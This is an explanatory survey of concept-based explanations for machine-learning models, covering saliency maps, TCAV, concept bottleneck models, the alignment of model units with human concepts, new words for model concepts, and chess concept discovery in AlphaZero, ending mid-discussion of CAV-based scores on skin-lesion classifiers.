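# Concept-based explanations of AI models: post-hoc and ante-hoc methods, and why both depend on what the concepts mean

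## What a concept-based explanation is

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms that people use, such as "striped chest" for a photograph of a bird or "bone spur" for an x-ray of a knee. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that develops ways to find out why a model gave a particular answer. Most earlier methods in that field trace an answer back to the model's raw inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Research on concept-based explanations has dealt mainly with image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, but methods also exist for text, graphs and video.

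### From pixels to a label

A digital colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the rules for these computations. It goes through many examples with known answers and adjusts the network until its outputs mostly match them. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, describes the trained network as a hierarchy of feature extractors that turns the input into a feature space suited to one task.

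A network's *representation* of an input is the numbers it computes internally from that input. A *label* is the final answer that the user wants from the model, such as the species of a bird. The last layer uses the representation to compute a score for each possible label, and the model outputs the label with the highest score.

The numbers in the representation have no names. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, treat this as a translation problem. The state of a network is a point in a vector space E_m, whose axes are things like pixel values and neuron activations. People think in a different space, E_h, whose axes are concepts, and an interpretation is a function g: E_m → E_h. Kim and colleagues accept that g may leave parts of the network's state unexplained and cannot cover every concept people have.

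### Why highlighted pixels are ambiguous

The usual explanation for an image classifier is a saliency map, a copy of the picture with the important pixels highlighted. Many methods measure importance with a derivative, ∂h_k(x)/∂p, where h_k(x) is the network's score for label k on image x and p is the value of one pixel. A large derivative means that a small change to the pixel would have a large effect on the score.

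Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, show what a saliency map leaves out. A classifier tags a photograph of a red sports car as "positive", and the saliency map highlights the car's pixels. The model may have responded to the presence of a car, the colour red or the sporty shape, but the map is the same in each case because all three are in the same pixels. A model that responds to red will tag a fire engine as positive and miss a blue sports car, while one that responds to the sporty shape will do the opposite.

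A saliency map can be ambiguous even about which label it explains. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially alike. Saliency maps tend to pick out edges, and an image has the same edges whichever label is being explained. Rudin grants them only one use, showing which parts of an image a classifier ignores.

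Kim and colleagues tested whether people can interpret saliency maps correctly. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, and varied how often the caption matched the object. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to determine whether it had relied on the object or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at pictures with their saliency maps and rated how important the object and the caption had been to the network. The workers correctly identified which was more important 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

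This was an easy case for saliency maps, because the caption and the object occupy different parts of the picture. Knowing where the evidence lies would have been enough here, though it would not be for the red sports car. Still, the experiment was small and covered only two kinds of map. It is evidence against those maps, but it doesn't show whether concept-based explanations would do better, because the workers didn't see any.

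### The same decision as a list of concepts

A *concept* is a property of an input that a person can name and recognise, such as "red" or "striped chest". A *concept vocabulary* is the set of concepts that explanations can use. In the sports car example, the vocabulary is "car", "red" and "sporty", and the label is "positive".

Each concept in the explanation has a value, which is the degree to which the concept is present in the picture, and a weight, which is how much its presence counts towards the label. *SketchXplain* (2026), which describes a system that explains image classifiers with sketches, separates the two because a concept can be plainly present and make no difference to the label. In the simplest models, the score for the label is the sum of each concept's value times its weight. The table shows this for two imaginary models with invented numbers. Both models tag a picture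 as positive when the score exceeds 1.

| Concept | Value | Weight in model A | Contribution in A | Weight in model B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| red | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| sporty | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Score | | | 2.08 | | 2.08 |

The two models give the same answer with the same score, and a saliency map could highlight the same car in both cases. But their concept lists differ, and a reader can use them to predict how each model will answer on another image. For a blue sports car, the value of "red" falls to zero, so model A scores 1.90 and still answers "positive", while model B scores 0.28 and does not.

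Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give this kind of explanation a formal definition. Their basic model is

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x),

where h_i(x) is the value of concept i on input x and θ_i(x) is its weight. The explanation of f(x) is the set of pairs (h_i(x), θ_i(x)). The weights may depend on the input, which lets the model fit complicated data, but they must change slowly as the concept values change. Without that condition the weights for one picture would be no guide to a slightly different one, and the prediction about the blue car would have no basis. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also require k to be small. Rudin cites the psychological rule of thumb that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two.

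### Concepts that people choose and concepts that algorithms discover

A vocabulary can come from people, as when a radiologist lists the signs that matter in a knee x-ray or a birdwatcher lists beak shapes and wing colours. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) calls these symbolic concepts and notes that they generally require extra data in which someone has marked where each concept is present.

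An algorithm can also discover concepts, for example by grouping inputs that lie close together in the network's representation. In a bird classifier, it might find a cluster of green birds. This requires no annotation, but the cluster comes without a description of what it represents. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) says that a concept is hard to define precisely and sets conditions instead. Each example of a concept should be meaningful on its own, like a patch of striped fur but unlike a single pixel, and different people should attach similar meanings to it. The examples should also resemble one another and differ from the examples of other concepts.

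An experiment by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola on handwritten digits shows how much the reader has to interpret. Their network learned a handful of concepts by itself, and they illustrated each one with the training images that activated it most. "Concept 3" counted strongly in favour of the network's answer on two different digits. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola judged from its images that it seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens. Their reading is reasonable, but it is a guess based on a few pictures, and they supplied the name "diagonal stroke" themselves.

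Concepts that people choose have clear names from the start, but the network may not use anything that corresponds to them.

### Explaining a finished model or building the explanation in

A researcher extracts a *post-hoc explanation* from a model that was trained without explanation in mind. The researcher searches the trained network's representation for concepts, for instance by finding a concept activation vector, a direction that separates examples of a concept from other inputs.

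An *ante-hoc explanation* is built into the model's design, so the model computes its answer using the same terms that the explanation uses. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts and then uses them to predict the label.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's decision depended on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that it should be separated from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then justifies another model's decisions. Its justifications may persuade readers, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the other model computed.

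### Where the approach came from

Models that predict through named attributes existed before deep learning became the dominant approach to image recognition. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues built one for faces, and Lampert and colleagues built one for animals. Networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate, and as Koh, Nguyen and colleagues recount in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), this left the impression that a model could not both be accurate and reason in human concepts.

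Around 2017, researchers began using concepts again, this time to inspect networks that had already been trained. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared single units inside trained networks with a large collection of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Some units responded to recognisable things such as lamps, although nobody had trained them to. The method can find only concepts marked in the collection, so a unit that responds to something else gets a low score, even if a person would easily recognise what it responds to. Later that year, Kim and colleagues let users define their own concepts with sets of example pictures, and in one case 30 pictures were enough. Doubts about saliency maps helped motivate this work. Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that networks with random parameters produce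 maps similar to those of trained networks.

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola built concepts into the model itself. Other designs followed in 2019, including networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images. In 2020, Koh and colleagues used modern networks to revive the older idea of predicting named concepts before the final output. Saliency maps are still used, and *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines them with concepts. It discovers concepts automatically and draws a map for each one, showing where in the image the concept appears and how it contributes to the prediction.

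### The datasets and the names in them

Four collections of images recur in the experiments of this field.

- MNIST consists of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, as LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database*.
- dSprites, by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, contains 737,280 computer-generated images of a white square, ellipse or heart, one for every combination of shape, size, rotation and position.
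- CelebA has 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes for each, according to MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*.
- CUB, from Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as the colour of the belly.

In dSprites the concepts are exact, because the program that drew each image also recorded its shape and position. In CUB, online workers annotated the concepts, and Wah and colleagues warn that such annotations contain more errors and personal judgement than the species names do. Koh and colleagues therefore cleaned the data, keeping 112 of the attributes and setting each one by majority vote within a species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the annotation "black wings", even in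 a photograph where its wings are out of sight. In the cleaned data, then, "black wings" means something closer to "belongs to a species with black wings" than to what a birdwatcher would mean by it.

The same thing can happen inside a model. Suppose that the number model B uses for "red" also rises for glossy paint. The figures in the table for the red sports car stay the same. But for a glossy blue sports car, the value of "red" is still 0.9, and the model answers "positive" when a reader of the list would have predicted the opposite. The arithmetic in the list would be correct, but the list would still mislead the reader, who takes "red" to mean only a colour when the model's value also responds to gloss. Marconato and colleagues use the term alignment for agreement between what a concept means to the reader and what it stands for in the model. They point out that concept-based explanations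 assume the concepts are interpretable, although researchers have no settled account of what that requires.

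## When a person and a model mean the same thing by a concept

A concept-based explanation informs the reader only if its words mean what the reader takes them to mean. In the example of the glossy blue car, "red" did not. In 2022, Kambhampati and colleagues described symbols as a lingua franca, a common language that people and AI systems need even if the systems compute in some other way. Marconato and colleagues take a compatible view and try to define when such a language works. For them, learning interpretable concepts means learning a representation through which a machine and a specific person can communicate. They specify the person because vocabularies differ. An explanation for a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which the patient may not understand.

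### Turning a knob and watching what responds

The framework of Marconato and colleagues starts with *generative factors*, the things in the world that determine how a picture looks, such as an object's colour, position and lighting. The model turns the picture into a representation. The explanation is expressed in *units*, which are either some of the numbers in that representation or concepts that a researcher extracts from it. A person looking at the same picture assigns values to their own named concepts, such as "red" and "large".

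A person's concepts need not be generative factors. Most people know nothing about the biological processes in an apple tree that determine how a ripe apple looks. They use "redness" instead, which doesn't cause the apple's appearance but is easy to see and useful to know.

In a game of name transfer, the person works out what to call each of the model's units. The person has an imaginary knob for each of their concepts and a display of the units. Turning the "red" knob makes the object redder and changes nothing else. If one unit responds in a way the person can follow, the person names it "red". In practice, researchers approximate the game by collecting or constructing pictures with known concept values and looking for units that match those values.

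Changing one property of a picture while keeping the others fixed is a stronger test than looking through existing pictures. Suppose that most of the large cars in a collection are red. A unit that tracks size will then tend to rise with redness, and someone could easily name it "red". Changing a car's colour while keeping its size avoids this mistake. In causal inference, such a change is written do(H = h), which means setting a variable H to the value h regardless of its usual causes.

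### The definition of alignment

Marconato and colleagues first write their definition for generative factors that a person understands, and then apply it to the person's own concepts. Let H_i be the person's concept number i and Z_j the model's unit number j. The units are aligned with the concepts if one can write each of them as

Z_j = μ_j(H_π(j), N_j),

where π(j) is the number of the concept that unit j stands for, N_j is independent random noise, and μ_j is the function that converts the concept's value into the unit's value. Every concept must have at least one unit, and the functions must meet two conditions:

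- Each unit depends on one concept only. As long as H_π(j) keeps its value, Z_j stays the same apart from noise, even if someone forces all the other concepts to change.
- Each unit changes monotonically with its concept. For every pair of values h′ > h, the average of μ_j(h′, N_j) is greater than the average of μ_j(h, N_j), or else it is smaller for every such pair.

Under this definition, a unit can use a different scale from the person's, and several units can represent the same concept. For example, one unit might give temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit.

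In an invented example that illustrates the conditions, each object has a redness from 0 to 1 and a size of either 0 (small) or 1 (large).

| Redness | Size | Aligned unit | Mixed unit | Scrambled unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The aligned unit's value rises whenever redness rises and doesn't change with size. It rises by uneven amounts, which the definition permits. The mixed unit responds to both redness and size, so a value of 5 could come from a small object that is fully red or a large one with no red.

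The scrambled unit also ignores size, but as redness increases, its value goes from 5 to 10 and then down to 0. Suppose a classifier gives this unit a positive weight and an explanation calls it "red". Then "red" contributes most for a half-red object and nothing for a fully red one. The unit contains full information about redness, but a reader who takes its name literally will predict the wrong answers.

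### Why disentanglement is not enough

The scrambled unit is disentangled. *Disentanglement* means that each unit carries information about only one underlying factor, and researchers have often linked it to interpretability. Marconato and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the one-concept condition if the noise terms are independent. Disentanglement does not require monotonicity, so a representation can be perfectly disentangled and still be useless for name transfer. In the worst case, a disentangled unit could have the value 5 both for no red and for full red, and nobody could tell from that value whether the picture had no red or full red.

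A standard measure of disentanglement, from Suter and colleagues, also cannot distinguish the aligned unit from the scrambled one. It measures how far a unit's average value, with one factor fixed, moves when someone also forces the other factors to particular values. With redness fixed at 1 and small and large objects equally common, the mixed unit's average is 7.5. Making the object large moves the average to 10, a shift of 2.5. For both the aligned and the scrambled unit, the shift is 0.

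Monotonicity therefore needs its own test. Marconato and colleagues propose turning a knob by different amounts and using a rank correlation to check whether larger turns produce larger changes in the representation. An existing measure called linear DCI tests both conditions by fitting a linear formula that predicts the concepts from the units. But it is stricter than the definition, so the aligned unit in the table would score lower because 0, 2.5 and 10 do not lie on a straight line.

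Alignment also reduces the number of annotated examples needed to find out what the units stand for. If a representation contains all the information about ten yes-or-no concepts but scrambles them together, a researcher may need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 annotated examples to work out the correspondence. If the units are aligned, changing each unit once is enough, so ten examples will do. Alignment also rules out leakage, in which a unit carries information about some other concept, because each aligned unit must represent only one concept.

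### Concepts that come in groups or cause one another

Some concepts take more than one number to express. A model may record an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks of left and right, up and down. Neither number matches one of the person's concepts, but together they give the position exactly. To cover such cases, Marconato and colleagues extend the definition to blocks of units. Each block may depend on only one block of the person's concepts, and the person must be able to follow the conversion and reverse it. The concepts in a block must also belong together, because probably no one could interpret a block that combined "nose shape" with "sky colour", even if a computer could separate them again. Whether a person can follow a conversion is a psychological question, which Marconato and colleagues leave to user studies.

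Concepts can also affect each other. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour, and the colour unit in an aligned representation tracks that change. But if someone raises the temperature unit directly, and the model has no internal link from that unit to the colour unit, the colour unit doesn't change. The representation then describes white-hot metal as grey. So two units can pass the name-transfer game and still not behave like the person's concepts when a user changes their values.

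### Different readers, and concepts nobody mentions

Under this definition, whether a unit is interpretable depends on the person. For example, a unit might measure the area of road a car takes up. A parking attendant who thinks in terms of "size" can name it at once. For an engineer who thinks of length and width separately, it is a mixed unit, because it responds to both. This seems right, since the engineer cannot tell from the unit which of the two has changed. Anyone who certifies a model's concepts as interpretable therefore has to say for whom.

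Most annotations come from online workers or existing collections and may combine labels from people who use the same word differently, so a model that matches them perfectly may not be aligned with any particular reader. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on these general annotations first, then adjusting the model with a few from the person who will use it. It is an open question how to estimate alignment without a full set of that person's annotations.

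Colour blindness is a harder case. Red and green light produce different pictures, and a model can have a unit that tracks red precisely, but a reader who cannot tell red from green will see the unit change while the picture seems to stay the same. By the definition, the unit is not aligned with that reader's concepts. The reader indeed cannot check the unit against the picture, but the definition may be too strict about what the reader can understand, because colour-blind people know that others see a difference and can ask someone whether the car is red. The framework models the concepts that a person can recognise in a picture and leaves out words that people use on the authority of others.

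Marconato and colleagues think approximate alignment is often enough, since people communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what their words mean. How much error is tolerable depends on the application. Concepts that never appear in an explanation don't need to be aligned, and neither do values that never occur. For example, a model that judges whether apples are ripe needs to represent red reliably, but how its colour unit responds to blue hardly matters.

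Alignment isn't sufficient either. A reader may be inattentive or overwhelmed by a long list of concepts. The explanation may also be unfaithful, because a post-hoc method can describe a picture in well-aligned concepts and still be wrong about which of them the model used. In such a method, alignment depends on how the person's concepts relate to the extracted ones, while faithfulness depends on how the extracted concepts relate to the model.

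### Explanation as translation

Marconato and colleagues compare single terms. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, compare whole inferences. Let m be the model's function from inputs to outputs, h the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to this user if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

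On the left-hand side, the model computes an answer and the user translates it. On the right-hand side, the user translates the input and works out the answer alone.

One example is a model that decides whether a digit is even, using two features that translate as "one" and "red". For a zero that is not red, the features are (0, 0) and the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". A person who is told that the digit is not a one and not red, and who knows that it is a zero or a one, also concludes that it is even. If the model's translated output matches the person's conclusion for some inputs but not all, the model is partially interpretable.

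Checking every input is impossible in practice, because even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, and one check covers every picture with the same concept values. Checking combinations instead of pictures works only if the concepts retain all the information relevant to the label and the translation is sound. A sound translation maps each word to one that applies to the same objects, as when "red" is translated as the Latin *rubrum* rather than *unum*, "one".

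Even when a model meets these requirements, its concept labels can be wrong. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a model with concepts labelled in Latin, *nulla* for zero and *unum* for one, and the label *par* for even. Given a zero, the model assigns 0 to *nulla* and 1 to *unum*, and correctly outputs *par*. If τ translates *unum* as "zero" and *nulla* as "one", the two routes also agree. But a user who knows Latin will read that the digit is a one and therefore even. Barbiero and colleagues class this as a reasoning shortcut and say removing it requires extra information. A developer can set the intended translation before training, or test the concepts afterwards and swap the labels back.

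The swapped words also show that a unit can meet the formal definition of alignment and still have the wrong name. If every picture contains either a zero or a one, the *unum* unit depends on a single concept and always falls when "one" rises. It meets both conditions, since the definition allows a unit to fall as its concept rises. Alignment guarantees only that a person can find the right name by turning the knob.

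### New words for a model's concepts

In all these cases, the person has a concept that could match the unit. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people often have no such concept. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and expect differences even where the concepts seem to match. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model that correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new word, such as "sentiment_M" (M for machine), because the ordinary word encourages researchers to assume that the unit behaves like the human concept.

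One objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap. Another objection is that people can describe any new concept with the words they have. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible but say long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, while a short word like "house" combines easily into "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument for new words, but it is weaker than the claim in their title, because if a long description is possible, people can understand the concept with existing vocabulary, only less conveniently.

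One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding, so the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent. Each training example contains a request that uses the word, one response that fits the intended meaning, and one that doesn't.

Two experiments taught Gemma, a language model from Google, new words for human concepts. In one, the new word replaced "ensure" in instructions to write a response of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the length requirements with "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word. The other experiment taught a word for diversity and tested it with a game in which Gemma guessed a number from 1 to 9. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance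 of including a randomly chosen target, whereas 10 random guesses have a 69% chance. With the new word, Gemma's guesses were much more varied and much more likely to include the target.

A third experiment went in the opposite direction, conveying a concept from the model to people. Gemma scored its own responses, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a word, "good_M", on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Responses to requests for "extremely good_M" answers averaged 3.8 on Gemma's five-point scale, against 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". Gemma refused a request for an "extremely not good_M" tiramisu recipe, and refusals were often among the responses it scored lowest. The word evidently captured something about Gemma's scoring, though the difference is modest. People still had to read the responses to work out what the word meant.

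Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, had the model describe such words itself. They trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery or single-sentence answers, and asked a later version of Gemma what each word meant. To test a description, they put it in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's ordinary behaviour and the training examples. Longer descriptions closed 83%, and the first synonym the model offered closed 25%.

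One synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack". "Give me a lack answer" means almost nothing to an English speaker, but adding the word cut Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The effect of "lack" on the model has little to do with what a reader would take the word to mean, so an explanation could pass a test of its influence on the model and still fail to communicate its meaning to a reader.

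### Teaching a concept without naming it

Chess is a useful place to look for concepts that people lack, because players have developed a detailed vocabulary over centuries. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without training on human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human concepts still correspond closely to its representations. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found less correspondence in the deeper layers of a different chess network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50 to 65% in deeper layers. The drop alone doesn't prove that the deeper layers contain new concepts,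 since they might encode the old ones in a form that the tests miss.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for new ones directly. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones from the same search, and looked for a direction v in its representation that separates them:

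minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ at every step t,

where z_t⁺ is the representation of the position after t steps of the preferred continuation, and z_t⁻ the same for a worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most of the entries at zero and so removes irrelevant information.

Schut and colleagues then kept only the concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another AI agent improved faster at relevant positions after training on examples of it. To test whether a concept was new, they compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters and checked that the concept contained information found only in AlphaZero's games. In the two late layers they searched, AlphaZero's games spanned more independent directions than the human games did.

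Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves, they tried again and chose the same moves as AlphaZero more often. In one position, AlphaZero withdraws its queen to begin a slow regrouping on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Most players would instead attack the weakened black king with a rook. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

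The players apparently learned something from the examples alone, without a new word for it. But there were only four players, and Schut and colleagues chose them partly because they are unusually good at extracting ideas from positions. Choosing the same moves is also weaker evidence than name transfer would be, because a player could find AlphaZero's move through an idea that agrees with the direction v in these positions but not in others.

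### How a missing concept distorts the others

A concept missing from the vocabulary can also affect the concepts in it. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow whenever the other shrinks. On a round earth, going deeper below the surface shortens both at once, and the traveller cannot make sense of this without the concept "depth".

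To detect such cases in a model, Parisini and colleagues compare named concepts with directions that an algorithm discovers in the representation without annotations. Let Z_rl be the similarity between two named concepts r and l, and let S_rj and S_lj be their similarities to a discovered direction j. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj · S_lj).

For the traveller, the two distances oppose each other, so Z_rl is negative. Depth opposes both distances, so the product on the right is positive, and the signs conflict. The similarities must give more weight to directions that affect the label. Ordinary geometric similarity failed to detect frustration in the experiments.

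In 600 simulated datasets, concept bottleneck models were less accurate under frustration than when the hidden concepts reinforced the known ones, and they also predicted the named concepts less accurately. Unrestricted networks did not lose accuracy. Parisini and colleagues then used real data to train one model on two concepts and another on the same two plus a third. For detecting sarcasm in news headlines, the first model had positive and negative sentiment, and the second also had the intensity of the sentiment. For telling gulls from terns in CUB photographs, the first had white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the second also had a solid wing pattern.

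In both tasks, adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the original two. Learning a new concept had changed how the model represented the old ones, which suggests that a developer cannot settle the meaning of each concept separately and then extend the list. But the evidence from real data is thin. The p-value was 0.0488 in both tasks, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers already knew which concept was missing because they had left it out.

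## Post-hoc explanation: finding concepts in a trained model

The best-known post-hoc method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), by Kim and colleagues. Someone who suspects that a zebra classifier relies on stripes can test this with a set of striped pictures, without retraining or changing the network.

### How TCAV turns example pictures into a score

The method has five steps:

1. The user collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a second set of random pictures.
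2. The network processes both sets, and the user records the representation a(x) of each picture x at one chosen layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. It finds a direction v and a number b such that v · a(x) + b is positive for most of the concept pictures and negative for most of the random ones. The direction v, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV).
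4. For each picture of a zebra, the user computes how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the picture's representation moved slightly in the direction v.
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which that change is positive.

To write the last two steps as formulas, let h_k(a) be the score that the remaining layers compute for label k from a representation a. The sensitivity of picture x to the concept is

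S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h_k(a(x) + εv) − h_k(a(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(a(x)) · v,

where the gradient ∇h_k lists how strongly the score responds to each number in the representation. A saliency map uses the same kind of derivative, but for a pixel instead of a concept. If X_k is the set of inputs with label k, then

TCAV = |{x in X_k : S(x) > 0}| / |X_k|.

Suppose that a layer has only two units, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four zebra pictures.

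| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | −1.4 |

Two of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which users read as no consistent effect. The score ignores the size of the sensitivities. If the fourth were −140, the score would still be 0.5. If the third rose from −0.2 to 0.01, the score would increase to 0.75. Kim and colleagues note that a measure could take size into account, but they chose the share of positive sensitivities because it is easy to interpret.

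Training a CAV on any two sets of pictures produces a direction, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, the test rejected "dotted" for zebras, even though its score was high.

Some of the concepts that passed were unsurprising, such as "red" for fire engines. Others revealed biases, such as "female" for aprons. Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a scale from 0 to 4. The signs that doctors look for had high scores for grade 4. A type of aneurysm that points to a higher grade had a high score for grade 1, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to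 tell the model to give that sign less weight.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on the networks from their caption experiment because they already knew whether the object or the caption mattered more to each one. They made one CAV from ordinary pictures of the object and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the object, and the object's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers, the networks differed, and the object's score was higher in networks that were more accurate on pictures without captions.

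The result supports TCAV's accuracy in a case where the two concepts are easy to tell apart. It doesn't show whether people understand TCAV scores, because the fifty workers in the experiment saw only saliency maps.

### Letting an algorithm find the concepts

TCAV can test only the concepts that a user supplies. ACE, the method in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, finds candidate concepts automatically. It cuts pictures with the same label into segments at several scales and passes each segment through the network. It then groups segments with similar representations, discards the outliers, and computes a TCAV score for each group.

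ACE puts each segment in a single group, although a piece of a picture can show several concepts at once. CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, uses matrix factorisation to allow for this. It arranges the representations of many image crops as the rows of a matrix A and looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

A ≈ UW.

Each row of W is a direction that stands for one concept, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. For example, if the directions are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), a crop with the representation (3, 1, 2) contains the two concepts in amounts 2 and 1. Since no amount is negative, concepts can only add together, which makes them easier to picture as parts. CRAFT then varies the amounts and measures how much the label's score changes. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT can split it at an earlier layer. Sparse autoencoders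 are networks that apply the same idea with many more directions.

A list of discovered concepts may leave out most of what the network uses. In 2020, Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score to measure this. They reduce each representation to its values along the chosen concept directions, train a small function to rebuild the representation from those values, and feed the result into the remaining layers. If A_c is the accuracy after this detour, A the network's original accuracy and A_r the accuracy of random guessing, then

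completeness = (A_c − A_r) / (A − A_r).

Suppose a network has 90% accuracy on ten equally common labels, where guessing gives 10%. If its accuracy is 74% when its later layers receive activations reconstructed from the concept scores, completeness is (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8. Yeh and colleagues also searched for directions with high completeness, and divided the completeness score among the concepts according to how much each adds to different combinations of the others.

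A high completeness score means that the concept values retain enough information to reproduce the network's answers, but people may still be unable to understand them. With enough directions, the function could rebuild the representation even from arbitrary ones, so completeness is informative only for a short list of concepts that people can recognise.

### Whether the network uses what it encodes

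If a linear classifier can detect stripes in a representation, the representation contains information about stripes, but the later layers may not use it. TCAV uses the gradient for this reason. However, the gradient only measures the effect of a small movement along v, and v may represent more than the concept.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ICON decomposition* with classifiers of skin lesions. They added an image artefact, a microscope lens, to some of the pictures. One classifier was trained without the artefact, so it could not have learned to rely on it. They tested this classifier on several collections of pictures, in which the correlation between the artefact and melanoma, a skin cancer, ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. CAV-based scores for the artefact's importance were substantial in every collection. The score from a linear probe, which only measures how well a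 concept can be detected, rose with the correlation to as much as 12% of the total importance. Because the classifier was the same every time, this rise came entirely from the test pictures.

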